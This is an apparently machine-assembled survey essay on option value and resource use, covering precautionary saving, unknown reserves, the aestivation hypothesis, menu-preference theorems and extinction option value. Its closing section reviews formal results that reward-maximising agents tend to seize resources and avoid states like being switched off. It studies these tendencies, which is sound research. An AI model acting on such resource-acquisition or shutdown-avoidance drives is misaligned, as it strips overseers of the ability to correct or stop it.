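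Rivalry can determine whether a stock that regrows survives or collapses. If a fish stock would grow by 15% a year without fishing and γ is 0.9, it still grows by 3.5% a year when two fleets are bound by fixed plans, but shrinks by about 6% a year when they respond to each other.

All the staff in these examples have the same utility function and discount factor, and all choose their best plan. An observer who saw only the fuel gauge might call one station prudent and another reckless, though they differ only in their risk of fire. This counts against treating the pace of use as a sign of intelligence. It also limits the convergence claim, because even a single goal can favor saving a resource in some circumstances and using it quickly in others.

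### Saving for bad years

Risk can also be a reason to use a stock more slowly. Suppose the staff need diesel for only two years, don't discount the second year, and expect a ship to bring 50 tonnes at the start of it. They have 100 tonnes now, which makes 150 in all, so they should burn 75 each year and carry over 25 from the first. Now suppose the ship will bring either nothing or 100 tonnes, with equal chance. The average delivery is the same, but they should carry over 39 tonnes and burn only 61 in the first year.

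With 25 tonnes carried over, one more tonne in the second year would add 1/25 if the ship came empty and 1/125 if it came full, an average of 0.024. In the first year, when they burn 75, a tonne adds only 0.013, so they should carry over more. This is *precautionary saving*, which the economist Hayne Leland analysed in 1968. It depends on the slope of the utility function being convex, which means that the value of an extra tonne must rise more in a bad year than it falls in an equally good one. Miles Kimball named the strength of this tendency "prudence" in 1990, and this is the prudence in Gollier and colleagues' condition.

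An agent can dislike risk without being prudent. If the staff's utility were quadratic, its slope would fall in a straight line, and they would carry over 25 tonnes whatever the risk, even though they would give something up to remove it. No theorem of expected utility rules out quadratic utility, though it describes most people poorly because it implies that the rich are more reluctant than the poor to take a given bet. Prudence is a feature of what an agent wants, so an agent without it could be as intelligent as one with it.

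### A stock of unknown size

Many owners do not know how much they have. In *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* (1978), Glenn Loury considered a planner who starts with probabilities for the size of a reserve and revises them based only on how much she has used. If she has used 60 tonnes and the reserve has not run out, she knows that it held at least 60. Murray Kemp had posed the problem in 1976 and found that the planner has a reason for caution under the usual assumption that each extra tonne adds less utility than the last. How much caution is best depends on the *hazard rate*, which is roughly the chance that the stock is about to run out, given that it has lasted this long. Since this chance can rise or fall as the stock is used, the profit per tonne need not climb steadily as it does under Hotelling's rule.

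Kemp and Long work out a simple case, which they compare to a dinner at which a guest sees the first course but doesn't know whether there will be a second. A mine has a top layer of known size. Below it there may be another layer, and the planner finds out only when she has exhausted the first. If digging costs nothing and relative risk aversion is R, with R below 1, a chance p of finding z tonnes has the same effect on her plan as a certain stock of

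p^(1/(1 − R)) × z

Suppose the top layer holds 100 tonnes, there is an even chance of another 100 below it, and R is ½. The lower layer counts as 25 tonnes, although its average size is 50. At 5% interest, the planner should start by digging 12.5 tonnes a year. If she used the average, she would start at 15. Her caution means she takes 16 years instead of 11 to exhaust the top layer. By then she is digging only 2.5 tonnes a year, and if she finds the second layer, she raises the rate to 10 tonnes a year.

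Kemp and Long exclude an R of 1 or more, because having nothing to consume would then be infinitely bad and there might be no best plan. In this example, a planner with logarithmic utility would never risk finishing the top layer, so she would ration her 100 tonnes forever and never find out about the rest.

Uncertainty can also lead a planner to extract a resource faster. In *Resource Extraction, Uncertainty, and Learning*, Hoel (1978) models a planner who must exhaust one deposit before starting on a second. Until then, she is unsure of the second deposit's size and extraction cost. She should use the first deposit more slowly if the second's size becomes more uncertain while its average stays the same, but faster if the second's extraction cost becomes more uncertain.

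The two results differ because only uncertainty about cost makes the second deposit more attractive. Suppose a tonne sells for 60. If it costs 50 to extract, the profit is 10. If it costs either 20 or 80, with equal chance, the owner earns 40 in the first case and leaves the tonne in the ground in the second, for an average profit of 20. Uncertainty about size has the opposite effect, because the tonnes missing from a small deposit would have been worth more than the extra tonnes in a large one. Hoel also proves that a change in uncertainty does not change how fast the planner should extract if it leaves her expected utility the same. Loury had found the same for uncertainty about size when there is no explicit learning.

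Hoel observes that economists sometimes use a fixed stock as a simplified model of a resource that never runs out but becomes costlier to extract. Under uncertainty, assuming a fixed stock can lead to the opposite advice from assuming rising extraction costs.

A planner can also have reason to use up a deposit sooner in order to learn how much she has. Kemp and Long consider two mines with equal extraction costs, one of which may have a hidden second layer. The planner should exhaust the top layer of that mine first, because she then finds out sooner whether there is more below. For the same reason, she may even work a costly deposit before a cheap one, contrary to Herfindahl's rule. The same argument supports drilling a test well.

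### Waiting for a colder universe

Free energy is one of the two resources on Omohundro's list that no agent can reuse, and computation is one of the things that consume it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a minimum cost. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, so entropy has to rise somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, the computer must spend at least

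kT ln 2

joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature a joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, it pays for 100 times as many.

A computer can avoid most erasures. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that it can keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run all its steps backwards to return the memory to its starting state. None of this requires a minimum amount of energy, apart from preparing the input and writing the output. But heat and quantum effects will sometimes flip a bit, and correcting these errors means erasing information. Even the most advanced computer would therefore slowly use up free energy.

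Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) based a theory about alien civilisations on Landauer's formula in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. The background radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will level off at roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is now. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that time, would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should therefore gather resources early, go to sleep, and wake when the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offer it as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

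Their case rests partly on the convergence claim that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. They also assume that the amount of information a civilisation can process is a good measure of how much value it can create. The temperature floor matters because if the universe went on cooling for ever, waiting a little longer might always be better, and the civilisation would never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Even after the wait, computing quickly would waste energy, because computing warms the civilisation. Where its own waste heat sets its temperature, running 10,000 times more slowly lets it do ten times as much computing with the same energy.

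By the discounting used in the diesel example, a 10³⁰-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years is worth waiting for only if the yearly discount rate is below about one in 20 billion, assuming that value is proportional to computation. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a sleeping civilisation would not experience the wait, and so might not discount for it. That deals with impatience, but the civilisation could still lose its stock to larger versions of the fire and rivals discussed earlier. The wait would also be a mistake if the yearly chance of losing everything were above about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the civilisation would leave machines behind, with many backup copies, to guard its territory and stop newcomers from using it up. It would also need to control its own members, since a single impatient group could spoil the plan.

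A more basic objection concerns the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the resource a computer consumes is not energy but *negentropy*, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the most it could hold. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, at any temperature. (The first of these critics is the Bennett of reversible computing.)

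They build a model in which the aestivation argument works, to find what it depends on. A civilisation has a memory full of random bits, a store that supplies energy but can't absorb entropy, and surroundings that grow colder over time. The entropy from each erasure has to go into the surroundings, so the civilisation can erase more bits if it waits until the surroundings are cold. But real stores of energy can absorb entropy. For example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cooler body, until the two are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the pair was from equilibrium at the start, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the background radiation to cool. The universe today is full of such pairs, since stars are hot and the matter around them is cold.

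Bennett and colleagues find that a civilisation would benefit from waiting only under two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, so that none of it wastes negentropy by interacting on its own. It must also have used that matter up, leaving it all at one temperature, so that the only difference left to exploit is between the matter and the cooling radiation. Waiting then helps a great deal. Suppose the radiation starts at the same temperature as the matter and cools to a hundredth of it. By their formula, a civilisation that waits until the end can erase 94 units of bits, where the size of the unit depends on how much heat the matter holds. One that acts twice, first when the radiation has cooled to a tenth of its starting temperature and again at the end, can erase 13 units. One that exploits every small drop as it happens can erase almost none.

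Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, and his paper had already acknowledged that a computer can erase information by using up something other than energy. The reply removes the main reason for a civilisation to wait now, but it does not show that waiting is always pointless. Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model of the distant universe might undermine both sides' conclusions about the last stage. Before that stage, the cooling of space gives a civilisation a reason to take control of matter early, but not to delay using it.

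### Stars that burn unused

Unlike diesel in a sealed tank, much of the universe's free energy is lost if nobody uses it. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that stars are radiating their energy into empty space, so a civilisation that waits is continually losing resources. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. If advanced computers could use the stars' energy to run simulated minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

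Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to go as fast as possible. Burning starlight and extinction are both irreversible, but extinction is by far the larger loss, because galaxies last for billions of years and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would lose everything that remained. If the resources will last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes about 1% of them. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of that length to make such a catastrophe one percentage point less likely.

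The conclusion depends on the goal. Bostrom also considers people who care only about those who exist now or will come to exist in any case. If they think people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, they have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. This gives them more reason to hurry than someone who counts all possible future lives, even though the available stars and the dangers are the same for both.

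How much a delay wastes also depends on technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. Losing that starlight is a small loss for a civilisation that can turn any matter into energy, but a nearly total loss for one that can use only what stars give off.

Even a civilisation with the better technology would lose resources if it did nothing. Some gas escapes from galaxies, some matter falls into black holes, and the expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of reach forever. A civilisation that valued this matter might have to stop heavy stars from forming or keep galaxies from drifting apart, and some of this work would be visible from far away. Sandberg and colleagues take the absence of such engineering as evidence against aestivators who want to keep as much matter and energy together as possible.

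A quiet sky alone is not evidence that civilisations are conserving resources, because we would equally expect one if there were no civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking instead for places where galaxies lose less matter than expected, or where gravity binds together more matter than standard cosmology predicts.

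## Axioms for preferring a larger menu

The forest owner and the weather station's staff know what they want and are unsure only about facts of the world, such as how much the forest will pay or whether a fire will destroy the tank. Someone who doesn't know what she will want next year has a reason to keep her options open even if she knows everything else. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, was among the first economists to study this case. In the work that followed, an agent first picks a *menu*, a set of alternatives from which she will choose later. Her ranking of menus might show whether she wants options as a means to something else or for their own sake.

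### Kreps's theorem

Suppose a woman has to book a restaurant for a dinner several months away, and she is equally likely to be in a hearty or a light mood that night. In a hearty mood, steak will be worth 10 to her and fish 4. In a light mood, steak will be worth 2 and fish 8. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 6 on average, and so is one that serves only fish. If a restaurant serves both, she will order steak in the hearty mood and fish in the light one, which is worth (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 on average. The extra 3 is the value of flexibility. It comes from the same inequality as the forest owner's gain from the botanists' report, except that the diner learns about her own mood.

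If she already knew her mood, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best dish. She might then prefer the full menu to steak alone, or to fish alone, but never to both. A person who strictly prefers the pair to each of its members therefore reveals that she is unsure of her future tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this observation into a theorem. He assumed that the agent can rank all menus consistently, and added two axioms:

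- A menu is never worse than a smaller menu that it contains. This is *preference for flexibility*.
- If adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings no gain either.

Overcooked fish, worth 3 in the hearty mood and 7 in the light one, shows what the second axiom requires. It adds nothing to a menu that already has good fish, since she would never order it, so it also adds nothing to a menu of good fish and steak.

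Kreps proved that when the number of items is finite, anyone who satisfies these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

V(x) = Σ over s of [ max over b in x of U(b, s) ]

Here x is the menu, s runs over the agent's possible future tastes, and U(b, s) is what item b is worth to her under taste s, weighted by how likely she thinks that taste is. For the full menu in the example, the hearty mood contributes half of 10 and the light mood half of 8. Kreps derived these moods from the agent's ranking of menus rather than assuming them. An agent who never minds a longer menu and satisfies the second axiom therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants options only as a means to a good dinner.

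The second axiom excludes some people, such as a man who cares only about having a real choice, which he feels he has only when there are at least three dishes. Adding overcooked fish to a menu of just good fish makes no difference to him, but adding it to a menu of good fish and steak matters a great deal, because it brings the total to three. This violates the axiom, so no list of moods can reproduce his ranking.

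### What menu choices reveal about future tastes

More than one list of tastes can fit the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of an agent who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, each of these lists of future tastes would explain her ranking:

| | First list: tastes 1, 2, 3 | Second list: tastes 1, 2, 3 |
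|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Fish | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

By Kreps's formula, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 on the first list and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Longer menus rank higher on both lists, although the lists have no taste in common, because on the first she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while on the second she is never indifferent.

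Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the diner can have steak or toss a coin between fish and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and fish. On the first list of tastes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new toss. On the second list, the new toss raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because under taste 2 it is worth 1.5 and everything else on the menu is worth 1. Her reaction to the offer therefore shows which list is wrong. Dekel and colleagues prove that if she will judge lotteries by expected utility on the night, her ranking of such menus determines her set of possible future tastes, apart from technicalities when the set is infinite. A ranking of this kind exists under mild conditions. The main one is that she neither gains nor loses from being able to toss a coin between items already on her menu.

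Even then, her choices do not reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. In the original example, the two moods are equally likely. Suppose instead that the hearty mood has an 80% chance and makes steak worth 6.25 and fish 2.5, while the light mood has a 20% chance and makes steak worth 5 and fish 20. Every menu has the same value as before, so an observer cannot tell from her choices between menus whether a craving is common and mild or rare and strong. Dekel and colleagues suggest that the observer could separate how likely a craving is from how strong it is if the diner also cared about something whose value did not depend on her mood, such as money. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, proposes instead to watch how her choice of menu changes when she receives information.

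Dekel and colleagues wanted to model people who know that their picture of the future is incomplete, and who might therefore want flexibility without being able to say what for. They take no position on whether such a person foresees the tastes in the formula or only acts as if she did.

### Paying for a smaller menu

Some people would pay to have an option removed. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who in the morning wants a healthy vegetarian lunch but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant so that she won't have to resist. Their formula for the value of a menu A is

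U(A) = max over x in A of [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u is how good a meal is by her morning judgement and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian meal has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone is worth 4. If both are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian meal, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. The 3 is the cost of self-control, and she would give up that much to eat where nobody serves hamburgers. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would order it, and the menu would be worth no more than the hamburger alone.

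Robert Strotz explained such behaviour in 1955 by supposing that people's preferences change over time, so that a person in the morning tries to limit what she can choose at lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day, so they can call her better off without the hamburger on the menu and don't have to choose between her morning and lunchtime preferences.

The diner ranks menus consistently and satisfies versions of the other main axioms of expected utility theory, yet she prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. Her behaviour counts against the simple version of the claim that rational agents keep their options open. Preferring larger menus must therefore be an extra assumption, and it suits an agent who expects to choose well later. The diner also closes off an option because she thinks ahead, so an observer should be careful about taking a preference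 for open options as a sign of intelligence.

Under Gul and Pesendorfer's additional axiom, *set betweenness*, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, combining them gives a menu no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this is too restrictive. In a counterexample from their 2001 paper, one menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another has the same healthy snack and a salty one. A person who doesn't know whether she will crave sugar or salt might do worst with all three snacks on the menu, because one will tempt her whichever craving comes. The 2001 model allows for this by letting some future tastes count against a menu. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, considers an agent who expects temptation but is also unsure what is best for her. Such a person could reasonably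 want a menu with both steak and fish but no dessert.

An agent with perfect self-control can still have reason to bind herself when other people know about it. Schelling described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can see that holding out for a higher price is pointless. The buyer has no weakness to overcome, unlike someone who puts an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, one of Schelling's examples of private self-binding. He gains only because the seller believes he has lost an option.

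A longer menu also takes more time to read. Suppose each dish is equally likely to turn out to be worth any value between 0 and 10 to the diner, and that she loses 0.1 for each dish she considers. The best of n dishes is worth 10n/(n + 1) on average, so the ideal menu has nine dishes and is worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1. A menu of 40 dishes is worth about 5.8, less than the 6.5 a menu of two is worth. This assumes that she has to read the whole menu, since the other 31 dishes do her no harm if she can stop after nine.

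### Choice as an end in itself

All these diners judge a menu by the meal they get and by what it takes to choose it. Many philosophers and economists think that having a choice also matters in its own right. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On the standard view, she is equally well off whether she picks engineering from a wide range of good jobs or it is the only job open to her. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher most associated with the opposite view, points out that a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat.

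If choice has value in itself, it should be possible to say which of two menus gives more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for this:

- All menus with one option give equal freedom, because none of them gives any choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or taking the same option away from both, doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

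Together, the axioms imply that the only way to compare menus is to count their options. A menu of only teaching and a menu of only nursing give equal freedom, so adding law to both makes {teaching, law} equal to {nursing, law}. By the same reasoning, {nursing, law} equals {nursing, engineering}, so {teaching, law} equals {nursing, engineering}. Repeating these steps shows that any two menus of the same length give equal freedom. Since {teaching, law} gives more freedom than {teaching}, adding nursing to both shows that three careers give more freedom than two.

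Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and Sen thought the result absurd because it gives a person choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome as much freedom as one whose options are good, excellent and superb. He concluded that we can't judge how much freedom a menu offers without asking what people have reason to value. Counting also gives near-duplicates full weight, so a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees examines the difficulties of measuring freedom by how varied the options are.

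Foster finds that the first axiom is mainly responsible for the counting result. He weakens the second, so that a further option may leave freedom unchanged, and keeps only the half of the third that concerns adding options. The result is still a form of counting, in which freedom rises with the number of options up to some limit and then stays constant. (If the limit is one, all menus give equal freedom.) So anyone who agrees with Sen has to reject the first axiom, which implies that a person forced into a good job is as free as one forced into a terrible job.

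The philosopher Ian Carter defends a different position in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. He argues that freedom has *non-specific value*, meaning that its value isn't just the sum of the values of the particular things a person is free to do. Something can have non-specific value and still be only a means. People want money, for example, without knowing everything they will buy with it. Carter thinks freedom can be valuable in this way because people don't know what will turn out to matter, though he also considers it as a part of other goods and as an end in itself.

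### Whether uncertainty about taste explains the value of choice

Kreps's account explains much of this without assuming that anyone values choice for its own sake. In the example of Dekel and colleagues, the agent who prefers longer menus ranks them by the number of options, and two different lists of tastes can each explain her ranking. Foster, building on a 1995 proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow, describes when this happens. Suppose Jill has no idea how she will rank three careers, so that all six possible orders are equally likely, and that her first choice will be worth 2, her second 1 and her last 0. A menu of one career is then worth 1 on average, any menu of two 1⅔, and all three together 2, so Jill ranks menus by the number of careers they contain.

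The same approach can answer Sen's complaint. If Jill is sure she will never want any of the gruesome jobs, adding them to a menu of good ones adds no value under any taste she might have. If she knows exactly what she will want, the menu is worth only its best option. Counting and the standard view are therefore two ends of one scale, and a person's position on it depends on how much she knows about her future tastes. Klaus Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* likewise presents one theorem that can be read as being about either flexibility or freedom. Kreps's formula is also compatible with Carter's non-specific value, at least where freedom is a means, because the agent need not know which future taste she is providing for.

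But a formula that fits someone's choices doesn't necessarily explain why she made them. If Jill is certain that she wants to be an engineer and still gives something up to keep other careers open, Kreps's account can explain her choice only by assuming doubts that she denies having. We can't tell from her choice of menus whether she has them. Her later choices are better evidence, because if she picks engineering every time, from every menu, hidden doubts become hard to believe. The same is true of the woman who pays to renew a passport she never uses. This matters for interpreting experiments in which people overpay for options, since the experimenter must know what the options were worth to them.

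Another test is to let a diner who can have steak or fish also choose to have the waiter toss a coin between them. If she wants only a good dinner, this is worth nothing to her, because whatever her mood, the toss is no better than the dish she prefers. If she wants as many options as possible, the toss is worth having because it gives her three instead of two. Someone who paid for the coin toss would violate the condition that Dekel and colleagues place on menus of lotteries, and her behaviour would be evidence that she wants options as an end. A defender of counting options could reply that a coin toss isn't a real option, but would then need a rule for deciding which options are real.

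Kreps's account also leaves out how a menu came about. In one of Foster's variations on the example, Jill's society has removed engineering from her list because it considers the job unsuitable for women, and she becomes a teacher. The same list might instead lack engineering only because her society has no engineers. Kreps's formula gives both lists the same value, but Sen would count the interference as a loss of freedom in itself, under what he calls the process aspect of freedom.

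### When someone else inherits the options

In the dispute about whether humanity should try to survive in order to keep its choices open, the people who preserve those choices are not the ones who will make them. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future towards it. The philosopher William MacAskill added in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. On this view, even people who suspect that the future will contain more suffering than happiness have a reason to prevent extinction for now.

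In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal (2019) objects that the option is worth something only if our descendants are both able and motivated to change course. If they are wise, altruistic and well coordinated, the future will probably be good and they won't need the option. The future may be terrible if they are cruel or divided, but then they won't use it.

The value of being able to end a bad future depends on how often our descendants would do so. Suppose, for illustration, that survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth 100 or one worth −100. If our descendants would always end the bad future before it began, survival would be worth 50 on average. If they never would, survival would be worth 0. The option is therefore worth 50 if they would always use it when the future is bad, but only 1 if they would use it in 2% of those cases.

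In the forest example, waiting was worth 130 to the owner because she would decide for herself after reading the botanists' report. If she leaves the decision to a nephew who will clear the land whatever the report says, waiting is worth 110, and she should develop now for 120. If the nephew would clear the forest when the plants contain a useful drug and keep it when they don't, waiting is worth only 80. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, the nephew is like a diner who always gives in to temptation. He chooses by v, but the owner judges the result by u.

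*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several versions of this objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could now. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant parts of space before they have thought carefully about their values, they may be too far apart to coordinate on anything afterwards. The essay recommends putting some effort into improving the future humanity will have if it survives, and does not recommend extinction.

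Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, thinks the option value is still considerable, though not overwhelming. Even careful and well-meaning descendants could face a risk of causing great suffering, and they will know more than we do, perhaps enough to change their minds about which risks are worst. The disagreement depends on what would cause bad futures. If most would result from honest mistakes by decent people, later generations could recognize and correct those mistakes, and the option would be very valuable. Rozendal and the others expect most to result from malice, indifference or a loss of control. None of them has data on this, and it is unclear where any would come from.

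Rozendal and Bostrom also disagree less than it first appears, because Rozendal criticizes only preventing extinction. Bostrom argued for preventing any *existential catastrophe*, which also includes a permanent and drastic failure of humanity to achieve its potential. He wanted descendants with both great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely", and Rozendal objects that preventing extinction secures at most the powers.

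## Theorems about reward-maximising agents

The convergence claim is that most goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. Kreps's diner has a reason to prefer a longer menu because she doesn't know what she will want, but the agent in this claim knows exactly what it wants. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would still like to predict what it will do. Several researchers have tried to prove that such predictions are possible for agents that maximise a utility or reward function.

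### A region the agent doesn't care about

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2016 model, the world consists of regions, each in some state. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent knows how all of this works and picks the plan with the highest utility.

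Suppose the agent is indifferent between all possible states of one region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan still includes extracting resources from that region if two conditions hold. First, there must be a way to extract them that uses only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere and eventually returns all of those, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy used to make it. They call this a "cheap lunch". Second, the extracted resources must let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them.

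The proof compares plans that use the region's resources with plans that leave the region alone. A plan that leaves it alone can do no better elsewhere than the best result available without those resources. By assumption, some plan that uses them beats that result, and what happens inside the region doesn't affect the agent's utility, so no plan that leaves the region alone is optimal. The same is true for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

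Their example, the Bit Universe, illustrates how much the agent would take. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Spending a unit of energy changes a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region of four usable cells, and another region has four 0s, it burns all four cells and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as the region has cells, every optimal plan burns all of the region's cells or all but one.

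This agent uses up unburned cells, which are an exhaustible resource, so the proof supports Omohundro's acquisition drive but not conservation. The agent has no reason to keep a reserve, because it faces no uncertainty and only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents would have to rely on approximations. They also note that the agent in their model is separate from its world, which makes the model awkward for studying self-preservation.

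### A measure of what an agent could achieve

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study options more directly. They take a Markov decision process without rewards and ask which actions would be optimal under many different reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. When an agent follows a policy from a given starting state, its visits to each state can be added up, with later visits counting for less. Turner and colleagues call the list of these totals a *visit distribution*. Multiplying each state's total by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value from that starting state. They formalise the agent's options in a state as the set of visit distributions available from it.

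They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally under the reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent's choices cannot change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted sum of future rewards into an average reward per step.

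Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left door opens into a hallway that leads to one room, and the right door into a hallway that leads to three. An agent that enters a room stays there forever. Each hallway and room has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The left hallway has a POWER of ½, the average reward of its only room. The right hallway has a POWER of ¾, because the agent can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three rewards averages ¾.

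POWER is very close to Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, with reward functions in place of future tastes. But unlike Kreps's diner, the agent at the fork gains nothing from having access to rooms it already knows it won't enter.

### What "most" means

Suppose the left room has a reward of 0.9 and the three rooms on the right have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. A patient agent goes left. If we swap the left room's reward with that of any room on the right, the agent goes right. Turner and colleagues use the word *orbit* for the set of all reward functions we can make by reshuffling the same numbers among the states. They say that an inequality holds for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions satisfy it as satisfy the opposite inequality. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward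 functions, of which a single reward function is a special case.

Their Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that an agent can take in state s. Its main condition is that the options after a must contain a copy of the options after a′. This means that by swapping the labels of some pairs of states, we can turn every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a. At the fork, we swap the two hallways, and the left room with any room on the right. Given this condition, the proposition has two parts:

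- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.
- If a and a′ (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways to get from s to the states that lie beyond them, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

Both parts hold for every discount factor. If *a* offers an extra option that is the single best choice under some reward function, the reverse statements are false for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. The fork meets all these conditions.

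The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with a swapped version that favours going right. No two functions share the same swapped version, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would strictly reduce what the robot can do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. Of the theorem's applications, this one is the most similar to the forest owner's problem.

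The copy has to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues admit that such symmetries are hard to satisfy. If the right hallway took one step longer to cross, the agent would reach its room later and the copy would fail. Another of their theorems covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, and it compares only where the agent can end up. It implies that most reward functions lead these agents to avoid ending up in any one particular state, like being switched off, provided there are others in which they could stay. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediately being caught by a ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

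### How strong the tendency is at the fork

For a very patient agent, the hallways don't matter, and each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability ¾. This holds whenever the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. But the probability depends on how patient the agent is and how much reward it gives up to go right.

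| Version of the fork | Chance that right is optimal |
|---|---|
| Very patient agent (γ close to 1) | 75% |
| γ = 0.5 | 68% |
| γ = 0.1 | 53% |
| γ = 0 | 50% |
| Toll of 1 in the right hallway, γ = 0.99 | 74% |
| Toll of 1 in the right hallway, γ = 0.9 | 64% |
| Toll of 1 in the right hallway, γ = 0.5 | 8% |
| Rent of 0.25 per step in the right rooms, very patient agent | 50% |
| Rent of 0.5 per step in the right rooms, very patient agent | 27% |

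An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the two hallways, which are equally likely to give the higher reward. A one-off toll hardly matters to a patient agent, which will spend a very long time in its room. Rent does matter to it, because the charge never stops. On average, the best room on the right gives 0.25 more reward than the room on the left, so a rent of 0.25 is enough to remove the tendency to go right.

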